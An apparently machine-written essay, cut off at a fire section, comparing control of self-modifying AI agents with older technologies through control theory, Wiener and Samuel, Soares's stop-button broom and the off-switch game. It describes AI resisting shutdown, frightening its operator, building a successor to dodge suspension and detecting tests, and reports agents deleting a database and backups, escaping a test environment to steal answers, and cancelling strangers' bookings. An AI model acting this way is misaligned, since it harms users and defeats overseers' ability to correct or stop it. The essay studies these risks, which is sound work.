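# The control of self-modifying AI agents compared with fire, nuclear power and software

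## What it means to control a technology

People control a technology when they can see what it is doing, decide what it should do instead, and make that happen in time. They have managed this, though not without harm, with fire, nuclear reactors and ordinary software. AI agents are newer. They make their own decisions over long stretches of work, and some can change the program that makes those decisions. People still disagree about whether they pose a new kind of control problem or a harder version of the familiar one, and the dispute is hard to follow without a few concepts from engineering and AI safety.

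The word "control" also has a political sense. The 2019 essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* contrasts the engineer's worry that a machine will escape its designer's control with social critics' worry that it will work as its designer intends but fail everyone else. Both worries are reasonable, but they are separate problems, since a reactor can respond perfectly to its operators and still serve the wrong people. The comparison of AI agents with reactors or fire concerns control in the engineer's sense.

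### The control loop

A thermostat is the standard example of control. To keep an office within two degrees of 20, it measures the temperature, compares the reading with 20, turns the heating on if the room is too cold, and measures again. The second measurement includes the effect of the heating, so the thermostat can correct for its own overshoot as well as for changes in the weather. All control follows this loop of observing, comparing the result with what is wanted, intervening, and observing again. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) calls the steps sensing, decision-making and intervention, and finds them in companies and governments as much as in machines.

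The control loop can break in several places. Sometimes nobody sees the problem. Ice crystals briefly blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the false readings led to the loss of the aircraft. Incomplete data can mislead just as badly. A bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app will cut routes that elderly passengers use, because few of those passengers have the app.

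Control can also fail because the action comes too late. A thermostat that takes one reading a year does not control a room's temperature, even if its sensor and heater work well. A doctor may choose the right antibiotic but receive it after the infection has spread.

Control can also fail because the controller's action doesn't have the intended effect. In a blizzard, a heater may run at full power while the room keeps cooling. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby generalized this in 1956 as the law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs a range of responses wide enough to match the disturbances it will meet. The number of disturbances matters as well as their strength, so an air defence that can shoot down any single missile may fail against a thousand at once.

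People who can monitor a technology accurately and have the means to intervene can still make bad decisions. Before the *Challenger* launch in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the danger of cold weather to the shuttle's rubber seals, but NASA's managers launched anyway.

The thing being controlled in each of these cases does not act against the controller. A blizzard makes it harder for a thermostat to hold a steady temperature, but the storm does not change when the heater comes on. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried that machines that learn might outplay their designers.

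### AI agents and self-modification

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A chatbot uses a model to answer a message, then waits while a person decides whether to act on the answer. An AI agent uses the same kind of model to pursue a goal over many steps, acting through tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. If someone asks how to free up space on a server, a chatbot lists some commands, while an agent runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next one.

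An agent runs its own control loop, and the people who oversee it run a second loop around the first. The outer loop has to keep up with the inner one. How hard that is depends on the agent's autonomy, or how much it decides and does without a person's approval.

Requiring approval for everything would solve the problem but remove most of the point of having an agent. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this dilemma mathematically. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while the person either trusts or oversees, and the person's correction takes effect only if the agent has asked. Overman and Bayati chose that restriction to represent settings where forcing an intervention is too burdensome or not feasible. They prove that, if the two sides' incentives have the right structure, an agent that gains by acting more autonomously cannot make the person worse off by doing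 so. They treat the right incentives as something a designer must build in. Without them, the person in this model depends on the agent's readiness to ask.

Self-modification adds a further difficulty, because the inner loop itself changes. It covers any change that a system makes to its own memory, code, training or weights, and also the building of its own successor. It helps to separate four levels:

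1. The agent edits its notes. It saves text that it will read in later tasks. The model stays the same while its behaviour may shift, and a person can open the file and read it.
2. The agent edits the code around the model, which supplies the model's instructions, connects its tools and checks its output. A person can still compare the new version with the old and restore the old one.
3. The agent changes the model's weights, for example by choosing training examples and running the training. Nobody can read the resulting numbers as one reads code, so people learn what has changed mainly by testing.
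4. The agent helps to build the next model, by writing training code, running experiments or testing the candidate. The system that people examined and the system that they will eventually use are then two different things.

All four happen in 2026, some more than others. Note-keeping is an ordinary feature of commercial agents. Agents also routinely edit software, and in experiments, some have rewritten their own code. Agents still change their own weights mostly in research set-ups, within limits that people have fixed beforehand. At the fourth level, the leading developers already give AI a large part of the work of making new models, including some of the supervision of other AI systems, but people still decide what to train and what to release.

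### Active and passive loss of control

California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should report. Yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition of the term in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries.

Definitions of loss of control differ widely in what they require. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Institute for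 Security and Technology adds that the operator can no longer return the system to an earlier safe state, and grades its warnings from 0 to 5. Under a loose definition, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), even a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails technically qualifies.

These definitions all describe a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. This state can come about in two ways.

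In active loss of control, the system works against the people trying to control it by hiding what it does, disabling a monitor, copying itself elsewhere or resisting shutdown. This opposition does not imply malice. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities only by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and leave aside whether it has any experiences. They name three conditions for the severe cases: the system can undermine control, it tends to use that capability, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the chance.

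Passive loss of control happens when people hand decisions to AI systems and those decisions are, in the words of the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), "too opaque, complex, or fast" for meaningful oversight. The systems need not resist control. Overman and Bayati trace the problem to unwarranted trust and sheer volume. A small example comes from South Korea, where Starbucks promoted a tumbler that it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many people took the slogan as mockery of the democracy movement, and the company lost its chief executive. According to Chin and colleagues, the company's internal investigation pointed to a generative AI tool as the source of the slogan. Seven people had handled the campaign in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and the slogan was reportedly added later without being submitted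 for approval.

Control differs from alignment, which means making an AI system's own aims match what its developers and users intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment with the developer as sufficient for control but not necessary, because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable and adequate safeguards might still control a misaligned one.

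Chin and colleagues think that this whole discussion starts in the wrong place, because it asks what people can make the AI do and never says what control is. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. (Nobody controls the sunrise, however reliably it arrives.) Their definition has four requirements:

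- people can set goals, and change them when circumstances change;
- they have a working control loop;
- they have enough capacity to deal with disturbances;
- the parts of their organisation do not pull against one another.

Control always belongs to a particular person or group and applies at a particular level. A delivery company that loses a truck may still deliver every parcel, so it can control its deliveries without controlling every truck.

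People can therefore lose control through AI far below superintelligence, even if the AI gains none. Chin and colleagues give the example of Klarna, which slowed its hiring of customer-service staff after its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, most of them routine. Service on the unusual cases got much worse, and the company went back to hiring people. The AI had not resisted anything, but Klarna had given up capacity that it turned out to need.

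This definition usefully corrects accounts in which only a machine takeover counts as losing control. But Chin and colleagues accept that, by the same definition, people lose control when they miss a train, and governments do when they lose an election. A concept that broad cannot pick out what is new about AI agents, so the narrower concept of control over the system itself is better for comparing them with older technologies. They also argue that failures are certain to happen and that we should ask whether people can recover from them, which still applies under the narrower concept.

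### Six questions, and what would count as a difference in kind

The loop and its failures suggest the same six questions about a fire, a reactor, a computer worm and an AI agent.

1. Can people predict it? Prediction lets them put the safeguard in place before the trouble starts.
2. Can they see what it does? Nobody corrects an error that nobody has noticed.
3. Can they act in time? The right response is worth little after the damage.
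4. Can they stop it without its opposing them? An ordinary off switch assumes that the machine does nothing to protect itself from the switch.
5. Can they recall it once it has spread? Stopping one copy achieves little while others keep running.
6. Can they rely on tests made before it changed? A test result describes the system as it was on the day of the test.

The sixth is the least familiar. Barrett and colleagues explain that traditional hazard analysis works well when engineers can trace failures to broken parts and the system does not learn, adapt or develop new abilities. For AI, they propose a newer safety engineering method for finding failures in the whole structure of control, which can reveal hazards even when every component works as intended. But they leave systems that improve themselves, or modify their own training, to future work. Bengio and colleagues report that models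 now regularly detect when a prompt is a test, so a test result may mislead even before the model changes.

A bad answer to one of the six questions does not by itself show that AI agents are something new. The difference may be one of degree, which calls for more of the methods people already use, such as more sensors, faster responses, stronger barriers and better-trained staff. If the difference is one of kind, those methods fail in principle, however much people apply them. For a thermostat, a colder winter is a difference of degree and calls for a bigger heater. It would be a difference of kind if the room somehow warmed only the sensor each time the thermostat took a reading. Neither a bigger heater nor more frequent readings would help, because every reading would be 20 degrees, and the owner would need another way to find out the temperature.

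Under this test, a failure of control must hold "in principle", so failures that money or patience would fix do not count. The failure must also be new. If people have already met the same difficulty in an older technology and learned to live with it, it cannot be what sets AI agents apart.

Opposition looks like the strongest candidate for a difference in kind. Uuk and colleagues write that a system which actively resists correction is "qualitatively harder to recover from" than one that merely behaves unpredictably, but they give this as their reason for studying resistance and do not try to prove it. Their review of 19 studies, which covers only systems available up to mid-2025, rates the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. They also claim only that such a system is harder to recover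 from, not that every existing method would fail. People have long experience of controlling others who resist them, from prisoners to computer intruders, though how much of it would transfer is an open question. Even if the difference were clearly one of kind, control would still be possible, but people would have to invent new methods rather than scale up the ones they have.

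## The sorcerer's apprentice and the machine that cannot be called off

Opposition may be the strongest candidate for something new about AI agents, but the best-known story of lost control doesn't involve any. In Johann Wolfgang von Goethe's 1797 ballad *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, an apprentice uses one of his absent master's spells to make a broom carry water from the river for a bath. The tub fills, then every bowl in the house, but the boy has forgotten the word that turns the broom back into an ordinary one. He splits it with an axe, and both halves get up and carry water. He calls for his master, who comes home and sends the brooms back to their corner with a few words.

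Goethe took the plot from Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second century AD. In Lucian's dialogue *The Lover of Lies*, Eucrates describes his travels with an Egyptian magician who could dress a pestle in clothes and make it do housework. Eucrates overheard the spell and made the pestle fetch water. As in Goethe's poem, he could not stop it, and splitting it with an axe left him with two water-carriers. When a listener asks whether he can still do the trick, Eucrates says he can make a water-carrier but cannot turn it back, so the house would flood.

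The pestle and the broom both keep doing their job without resisting anyone. The boy sees the trouble and knows what he wants instead, so the first two steps of the control loop work. But he has no way to intervene, and when he improvises with an axe he makes things worse. An axe is a sensible way to stop most wooden things, but he doesn't know what makes this one move.

### Wiener and the machine that is too fast

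Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used the tale to argue against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore interfere with it at any moment. He thought this belief common and dangerous. He granted that people can probably understand whatever they build sooner or later, but he worried that they might understand it too late to intervene, just as a car may hit a wall before the driver can see it and react.

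In his retelling, Wiener supposed that the boy had to look up the stopping spell in his master's library. The boy might then have drowned before he found the page. The remedy exists and he can use it, but the broom works faster than he can read. Wiener compared this position to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. People who cannot keep pace with a machine's data may have a working off switch but not know when to use it until it is too late.

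Norbert Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by filling a warehouse with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that has learned war from war games may win on points but destroy the nation in the process.

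The bottle factory fits the rule less well than the broom does. Six months was long enough for someone to notice the problem, and the owner could have walked into the warehouse. He lost control because nobody looked, which is closer to the passive kind of loss than to a machine acting too fast for people to stop it. Better purposes would help with both of the failures in Wiener's examples, but regular inspection would have been enough for the factory.

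In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener returned to the tale of the apprentice and discussed it alongside W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". In Jacobs's story, a couple acquire a talisman that grants three wishes, and the father asks for £200. Their son then dies in the machinery at the factory where he works, and the company offers them £200 in sympathy. Wiener observed that magic is literal-minded and grants what people ask for, even when they should have asked for something else. He expected the same of automation, especially of machines that learn.

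Besides giving a machine the right purpose, Wiener advised keeping people able to intervene while it runs. Normally people run the control loop themselves and can turn back partway. He wrote that the danger grows when engineers build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over. For machine translation, he proposed that an expert human translator criticize the output, starting with single sentences instead of waiting for a finished text. He wanted medical machines to help a doctor reach a diagnosis without completing it alone.

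Wiener was more doubtful about fail-safe devices, which direct a breakdown into a harmless form. Engineers can design a pump, for example, to empty itself rather than explode when it fails. But they can design such a device only for a danger they already understand. This qualifies the argument from speed, though Wiener did not spell that out. People can delegate an emergency stop to something as fast as the machine if they know beforehand which condition should trigger it. Speed is a problem mainly where people would have to judge the situation as it unfolds.

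### Samuel's refutation

Wiener drew some of his best evidence from a computer program that played checkers. It periodically stopped playing to review its past games and change the weights it used to choose moves, such as those for captured pieces and mobility. This was a small case of self-modification. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the program could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines no longer had "completely effective control" of them.

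The programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, disagreed in a reply published in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. (Ada Lovelace had made much the same remark about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843.) Any intentions a machine seems to have, Samuel added, are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer has specified.

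Samuel had the better argument about whether machines have a will. Wiener had argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and gave the example of a clever Greek slave who ends up managing his duller Roman master. But the slave had a motive to resist, because he could want his own life back. A machine does not acquire such a motive merely by becoming good at its work, so the analogy assumes what Samuel denied. Wiener's warnings did not always depend on that motive. In an interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness" on the part of people, and Pinker quotes him making a similar point in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*.

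Samuel's other claim, that nothing comes out which has not gone in, is true of his checkers program but gives its programmer little control over it. Samuel supplied the rules of the game, the list of factors and the method of learning, but he could not have predicted the program's move in a position he had never considered. If he could, it would not have beaten him. Like the apprentice, whose broom does only what his spell put into it, a programmer can be the source of everything a machine does and still be unable to foresee it or correct it in time. Wiener's argument depends only on that inability.

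His phrase about subsidiary intentions implies more than he seems to have noticed. To carry water, a broom must reach the river, keep hold of the pail and go on working. Similarly, a program that is good enough at deriving the means to its goal will include staying switched on among them, even if nobody has given it a will.

*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reported a further reason for Samuel's confidence. He foresaw programs that would modify their own rules, or the way they modified them, and machines that would design and build more powerful ones. He thought people would still be in charge, because no machine could do any of this until someone had shown it how, which would take still greater understanding. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. But he thought the chance of building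 a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as that of every American having a coronary on the same night.

This premise now looks wrong. Today's AI models descend from the brain-inspired machines of Samuel's time, whose connections grew stronger with successful responses, though the models do not copy the brain. People train them without being able to interpret the weights that training produces. People learned to make such systems well before they had the understanding that Samuel thought they would need.

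Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* likewise counts Wiener among the prophets whose predictions failed. Samuel's verdict was fair for the computers of 1981. But Wiener's rule applies only to machines that people cannot effectively interrupt, so decades of experience with machines they could interrupt do not test it.

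### The broom's score

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a later version of the argument in a talk at Google, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* (2017). He accepted Samuel's premise and reached something like Wiener's conclusion. Soares said that an AI system never breaks free of its code, because its actions only follow from running that code, but that trouble can come from the code working too well.

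Soares uses the example of Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice and has to fill a cauldron. Soares imagines that Mickey writes a program for the broom. The program assigns a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom considers its available actions, estimates the expected score of each, and takes one with a high estimate.

Even with this modest-looking goal, the broom keeps fetching water. It gets no extra points for extra water, but it maximizes its *expected* score and can never be certain that the cauldron is full. Suppose it puts the probability at 99.9%, because there might be a slow leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If another pail raises the probability to 99.91%, the expected score rises by 0.0001, so the broom goes back to the river. The same reasoning applies to the next pail.

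A person would stop adding water because they care about other things too. Soares lists part of how a human might score the outcome: minus 10 if the workshop floods, minus a million if someone dies, plus 0.2 if the result is funny, and a great deal more. On that scale, even a one-in-100,000 chance of a flood would cancel the benefit of the extra pail. Mickey left floods out of the broom's score, so its calculation includes the tiny gain from another pail and no loss to offset it.

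The apprentice could add a penalty for flooding to the broom's score, but then he would have to think of everything else that could go wrong. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system maximizing a score based on only some of the things it can affect will often push the others to extremes. Telling the broom to stop once the cauldron is 99% likely to be full removes the pressure to go further, but a flood and a dry floor still score equally if both reach 99%. Soares treats "don't try too hard" as an open research problem because nobody had found a satisfactory way to write it down.

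If the broom's program can predict the effect of a stop button, the obvious safeguard, it will include the button in the same calculation as the leak. If there is an even chance that Mickey will press the button before the cauldron is full, the broom's expected score is about 0.5, and blocking the button can raise it to nearly 1. The broom will then oppose being switched off, although nobody programmed it to and it has no feelings about being switched off. This opposition is one of Samuel's subsidiary intentions.

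So Mickey changes the scoring rule. The broom gets 1 for a full cauldron while the button is off, and 1 for being suspended once the button is on. This creates two new problems. The broom might meet the letter of the rule by building a second broom to carry on and then suspending itself. And even if the definition of suspension has no loopholes, the broom now has a reason to influence whether Mickey presses the button. If it expects to fill the cauldron with probability 0.9 but is certain it can suspend itself, it can raise its expected score by 0.1 by getting him to press the button, for example by frightening him. If suspension is harder than filling the cauldron, it gains by keeping him away from the button.

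A more careful repair adds a correction that makes the two cases equal. In this example, the broom would lose 0.1 whenever the button was on, so it would expect 0.9 either way and have no reason to influence Mickey's choice. But Soares shows that this score makes the broom behave as if it were certain that nobody would press the button. The broom would not tamper with the button, but it would have no reason to keep it working, so it would accept an update that deleted the button's code as useless, or build helpers that ignored the button.

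Soares wanted three things: an operator who can switch the system between working and suspending, a system with no incentive to influence that choice, and a system with an incentive to keep the switch working. In 2017 he knew of no method that achieved all three. His argument applies to a system that chooses its actions by maximizing a fixed score and understands its own off switch. Such a system may have an incentive to influence whether the switch is used. How closely any actual AI agent resembles it is an empirical question, since developers do not write today's models as a fixed score and a search for actions that maximize it.

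### The off-switch game

Soares's broom takes its score as settled, but a machine could instead be made unsure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), studies this approach with a very small model. It responds to Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion of keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and examines when a machine would have reason to let that happen.

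A robot with a plan can carry it out without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets the plan go ahead or presses the off switch. The robot's payoff is the outcome's value to the human, which only the human knows.

Suppose that the robot considers the plan worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Its options then have these expected values:

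- Acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Deferring to a human who never errs: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the human stops the plan whenever it is bad.

Deferring is worth 3 points more than acting because it avoids a 30% chance of losing 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, the robot never does worse by leaving the switch alone, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the plan could turn out well or badly. The human's decision gives the robot free information about the plan, which cannot lower the expected value of its choice.

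But people sometimes block good plans and approve bad ones. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, deferring is worth 0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 10, or 7 − 10*e*. At an error rate of 10% that is 6, still more than the 4 from ignoring the switch. At 30% the two are equal, and above 30% a robot whose only aim is to benefit the human does better to ignore the switch.

The break-even point depends on how sure the robot is:

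| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In every row, the critical error rate equals the robot's estimate of the chance that its plan is bad. The robot should defer as long as the human's error rate is lower than that estimate.

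The original model is less crude about error. There the human mostly goes wrong when little is at stake, and the robot's belief about the plan's worth follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². For that case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive to defer as

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much more readily the human approves a plan as its worth rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the human's knowledge, which counts for more when the robot is more uncertain. The second is what the robot would lose if the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning. If the human's choices don't depend on the plan's worth, only the loss remains. Likewise, with the simpler numbers, deferring to a human who decides by tossing a coin is worth 2, half the value of acting.

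A machine is sometimes plainly right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation can lead an overconfident robot to treat a competent human like the toddler. Suppose a good plan is worth 10, a bad one −10, and being switched off 0. A robot is 99% sure its plan is good when the real probability is 70%, and the human supervising it errs 5% of the time. The robot estimates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it acts. Acting is really worth only 4, while deferring to the human is worth 6.5.

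Making the robot as unsure as possible does not solve this, because a robot with no idea of what people want cannot choose a plan worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that adding more uncertainty to protect the switch reduces its usefulness more as the number of possible actions grows. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), describes the requirement as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's irrationality.

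The model covers a single decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information. These limits matter for agents working over many steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, with another source, a robot might disable the switch, find out whether the plan is good, and only then decide. In the numerical example, a robot that could do this reliably would get the full 7 points without the human. The model's most fundamental assumption is that the robot's payoff is the human's benefit, which presupposes a good part of alignment and is not true of Soares's broom.

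Even so, the game is a counterexample to Wiener's remark about slaves. At least on paper, an intelligent agent can also be deferential if it wants what the other party wants and knows that it may be mistaken about what that is. Opposition arises from particular combinations of goal, confidence and human error, which a designer can try to avoid. Researchers have also tested whether current AI models accept shutdown. In some cases a model interfered, but researchers disagree about whether it did so because it tends to keep itself running or only because of how it interpreted conflicting instructions.

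### Genies with credentials

In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan update the old comparison with three incidents from that year. In April, a company's AI agent hit a problem during a routine task and ended up deleting the company's database and all its backups. In July, an OpenAI model left its test environment and broke into another company to get the answers to a hacking test. In the third incident, reported in August, an agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

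In each case, Schneier and Raghavan write, the agent completed its task in a way that went against the intentions of the people in charge. Ordinary software tends to fail by freezing or crashing, which the user notices, but these agents kept working. A benchmark that records only whether an agent finished would count the gym booking as a success. Schneier and Raghavan therefore propose a "genie coefficient", a measure of how far an agent's actions depart from what the person meant.

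The comparison with Wiener's literal-minded magic is apt up to a point. Nobody can list in advance everything a request leaves unsaid, and an agent with real accounts and passwords can quickly do damage as a result, before many people have had to agree to what it does. In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that King Midas could have wished for a narrower power, such as turning only rocks to gold. That works when the wisher knows exactly what he wants done, but people use agents largely to avoid specifying every step, and such a narrow request would leave them with much of the work.

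But Schneier and Raghavan are too sweeping when they also claim that AI has not yet learned to grasp the unstated context of a request. A current language model can answer a question about how to fill a cauldron with an unprompted reminder to keep the floor dry. Unlike Goethe's broom, an agent may therefore have the relevant information somewhere in its model and still act against it while pursuing a task. If so, clearer instructions will fix only some of the failures. Their descriptions of the three incidents do not establish how often the agent misread the request and how often it had the information to avoid the mistake.

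The broom is easier to control than any of these agents. The apprentice has watched his master use it, so he can predict what it will do, and he can see every pail it carries. It does not plan, so it neither foresees that the boy will fetch an axe nor tries to stop him. It also does not change itself, so a command that worked for the sorcerer yesterday will work today, and yesterday's trial is still good evidence. Almost all of the boy's difficulty is in acting in time. When he splits the broom with the axe, he has two brooms to stop, but one command stops both.

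Above all, the sorcerer comes home and knows the word that stops the brooms. He understands the spell better than the apprentice does, he stands outside the mess, and the brooms obey him at once. Developers can often stop an AI agent that is running on their own computers, but stopping it does not restore a database it has deleted. Soares's argument also shows that they cannot simply assume a capable enough system will leave their means of stopping it in working order.

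Wiener called the sorcerer's return a *deus ex machina* and thought that "The Monkey's Paw" followed the logic through. Nobody rescues the couple in that story. They use the second wish to ask for their son back, and something knocks at the door. They can still call it off with the third wish, which they use to send him away.

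## Fire, which spreads by itself and was tamed by accident and repair

A fire keeps burning without anyone's help as long as it has fuel, oxygen and enough heat to set more fuel alight. Burning releases that heat, so once a fire has started, it needs only more fuel and oxygen to spread. Removing any one of the three puts it out. Water cools the fuel, a lid on a burning pan cuts off the air, and a strip of bare earth leaves the flames nothing to burn.

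These remedies work best early, because a fire spreads from its edge and the edge gets longer. A fire that spreads over flat, even ground at 5 metres a minute in every direction covers less than a hectare after 10 minutes and has an edge of about 310 metres. After an hour it covers 28 hectares, and a crew that could have surrounded it at the start has almost 1.9 kilometres of edge to contain. *The fastest-growing and most destructive fires in the US (2001 to 2020)* (Balch, Iglesias and colleagues, 2024) gives the same geometrical reason why large fires tend to grow faster than small ones.

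### London after 1666

The Great Fire of London destroyed 13,200 houses, 87 churches and the halls of 52 livery companies (the city's trade guilds), according to UK Parliament's *An Act for rebuilding the City of London*. Parliament passed the Act in February 1667, five months after the fire. The text, reproduced in British History Online's *An Act for rebuilding the Citty of London*, required outside walls of brick or stone and a party wall between neighbouring houses, which made it harder for fire to spread between them. The party wall had to be one and a half bricks thick in the smallest houses and two bricks thick on the lower floor of larger ones. Charles II also wanted the main streets wide enough to keep flames from crossing them, as The National Archives' *Charles’ II plan to control building in London after the fire* shows.

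Parliament gave the rules some force. The city could appoint sworn surveyors to inspect building work. A house that broke the rules counted as a public nuisance, and a builder who would not give a bond to correct it or pull it down was jailed until he did. Whoever built first paid for the party wall, and the neighbour could not build against it until he had repaid half the cost, with 6% interest.

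According to the website The Diary of Samuel Pepys, London's ban on wooden buildings and thatched roofs was already centuries old when the Great Fire broke out in 1666, but people kept using both because they were cheap. A major fire in 1633 had not changed that. The Great Fire destroyed most of the old city, so the rules now applied to thousands of new houses at once, and nobody had to persuade owners to replace wooden houses that were still standing.

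Firefighting also improved after losses. Fire insurance began in London around 1680, and the insurers set up brigades to protect the houses they covered. In 1833 most of them merged their brigades under James Braidwood. He died in 1861 when a wall fell on him at a warehouse fire in Tooley Street, and the insurers, facing enormous claims, told the government that they could no longer protect the whole city. A public brigade took over in 1866. By then Boston had a telegraph system that carried alarms from street boxes to a central office. Alarms shorten the time before anyone responds, and a portable extinguisher lets people fight a fire in the room where it starts.

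### Small successes and a few disasters

Wildland firefighters call their first response to a new fire the initial attack, and it nearly always works. The US Forest Service and its partners estimate that they stop 98% of wildfires before the fires reach 100 acres (40 hectares), according to *The 98% Suppression Rate* (Avitt, 2022). The US Forest Service's *2025 Annual Wildfire Summary* reports that the agency kept 98.9% of fires in the Pacific Northwest from becoming large in 2025. Yet nine of the 1,404 fires on its land there accounted for nearly all of the 184,556 acres burned that year. Long-term national figures are similarly uneven, with 1% of fires accounting for 98% of the burned area in data cited by *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024).

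The success rate depends on what counts as an escape. Xu, Cheng and Dong (2026), in *A Nationwide Benchmark for Wildfire Initial Attack Failure Prediction*, studied 38,128 naturally caused US fires from 2016 to 2020. They counted a fire as contained if it stopped at 10 hectares or less and as escaped if it reached 50. They left out fires in between. By that measure, 6–8% escaped, depending on the year. Because the measure uses only size, the escapes may include fires that managers let burn in remote places as well as fires that crews tried and failed to contain.

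Burned area is also a poor measure of harm, since a fire can cross a lot of empty grassland without hurting anyone. Speed is a better measure. Balch and colleagues used satellite data to track the daily growth of more than 60,000 US fires. Those that grew by more than 1,620 hectares in a day made up 2.7% of the total but caused 78% of the building losses, two-thirds of the deaths and 61% of the suppression costs. Some fast fires are relatively small, such as Colorado's 2021 Marshall Fire, which destroyed more than 1,000 homes in an afternoon (Utah Public Radio, *Fast-moving fires are rare, but also cause the most damage to structures*, 2026). In 2023, a brush fire in Lahaina, Hawaii, escaped containment and burned through the town to the shore in two hours, killing 101 people.

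Most homes in a wildfire's path catch fire from embers that blow ahead of the flames. Firefighters can put out a burning roof, but in a fast fire too many roofs ignite at once and crews have to evacuate people instead. Their job is getting harder as fires grow faster. In the western United States, the average peak daily growth of fires was about 2.5 times as high in 2020 as in 2001.

Putting out small fires makes some large fires worse and harder to put out, because the fuel that didn't burn is still there. Fire scientists call this the suppression paradox. Kreider and colleagues describe a second effect, which they call the suppression bias. Crews can extinguish mild fires but not the fiercest ones, so the fires people experience are disproportionately fierce, even if no extra fuel has built up.

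To isolate the effect of suppression, Kreider and colleagues simulated millions of fires, because people fight at least some fires in almost every real landscape. Each set of fires had identical weather, fuel and terrain and differed only in how hard crews fought them. Under the most aggressive suppression, the share of each fire that burned at high severity more than doubled, on average. Average severity rose as much as it would from a century of drying caused by climate change. Suppression still reduced the total area burned, so the result does not support letting every fire burn. The researchers recommend letting more mild fires burn where that is safe.

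People can't control the terrain or the weather, but they can reduce the fuel available to a wildfire. UNSW's *Suppressing all wildfires risks making them worse* (2025) describes how Indigenous Australians long did this with low-intensity burns, until colonisation interrupted the practice. The US Forest Service now burns and thins forests too. Its chief, Schultz (2026), told Congress in July that the agency had treated about 3.3 million acres in fiscal 2025 and achieved its best initial attack success rate in 12 years. But at the same hearing, the subcommittee's chairman said that 72 large fires were still burning and more than 3.9 million acres had already burned in 2026, according to Wood Central's *US Wildfires Burn 3.9m Acres as Forest Chief Fronts Congress* (2026).

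### Fires that make their own weather

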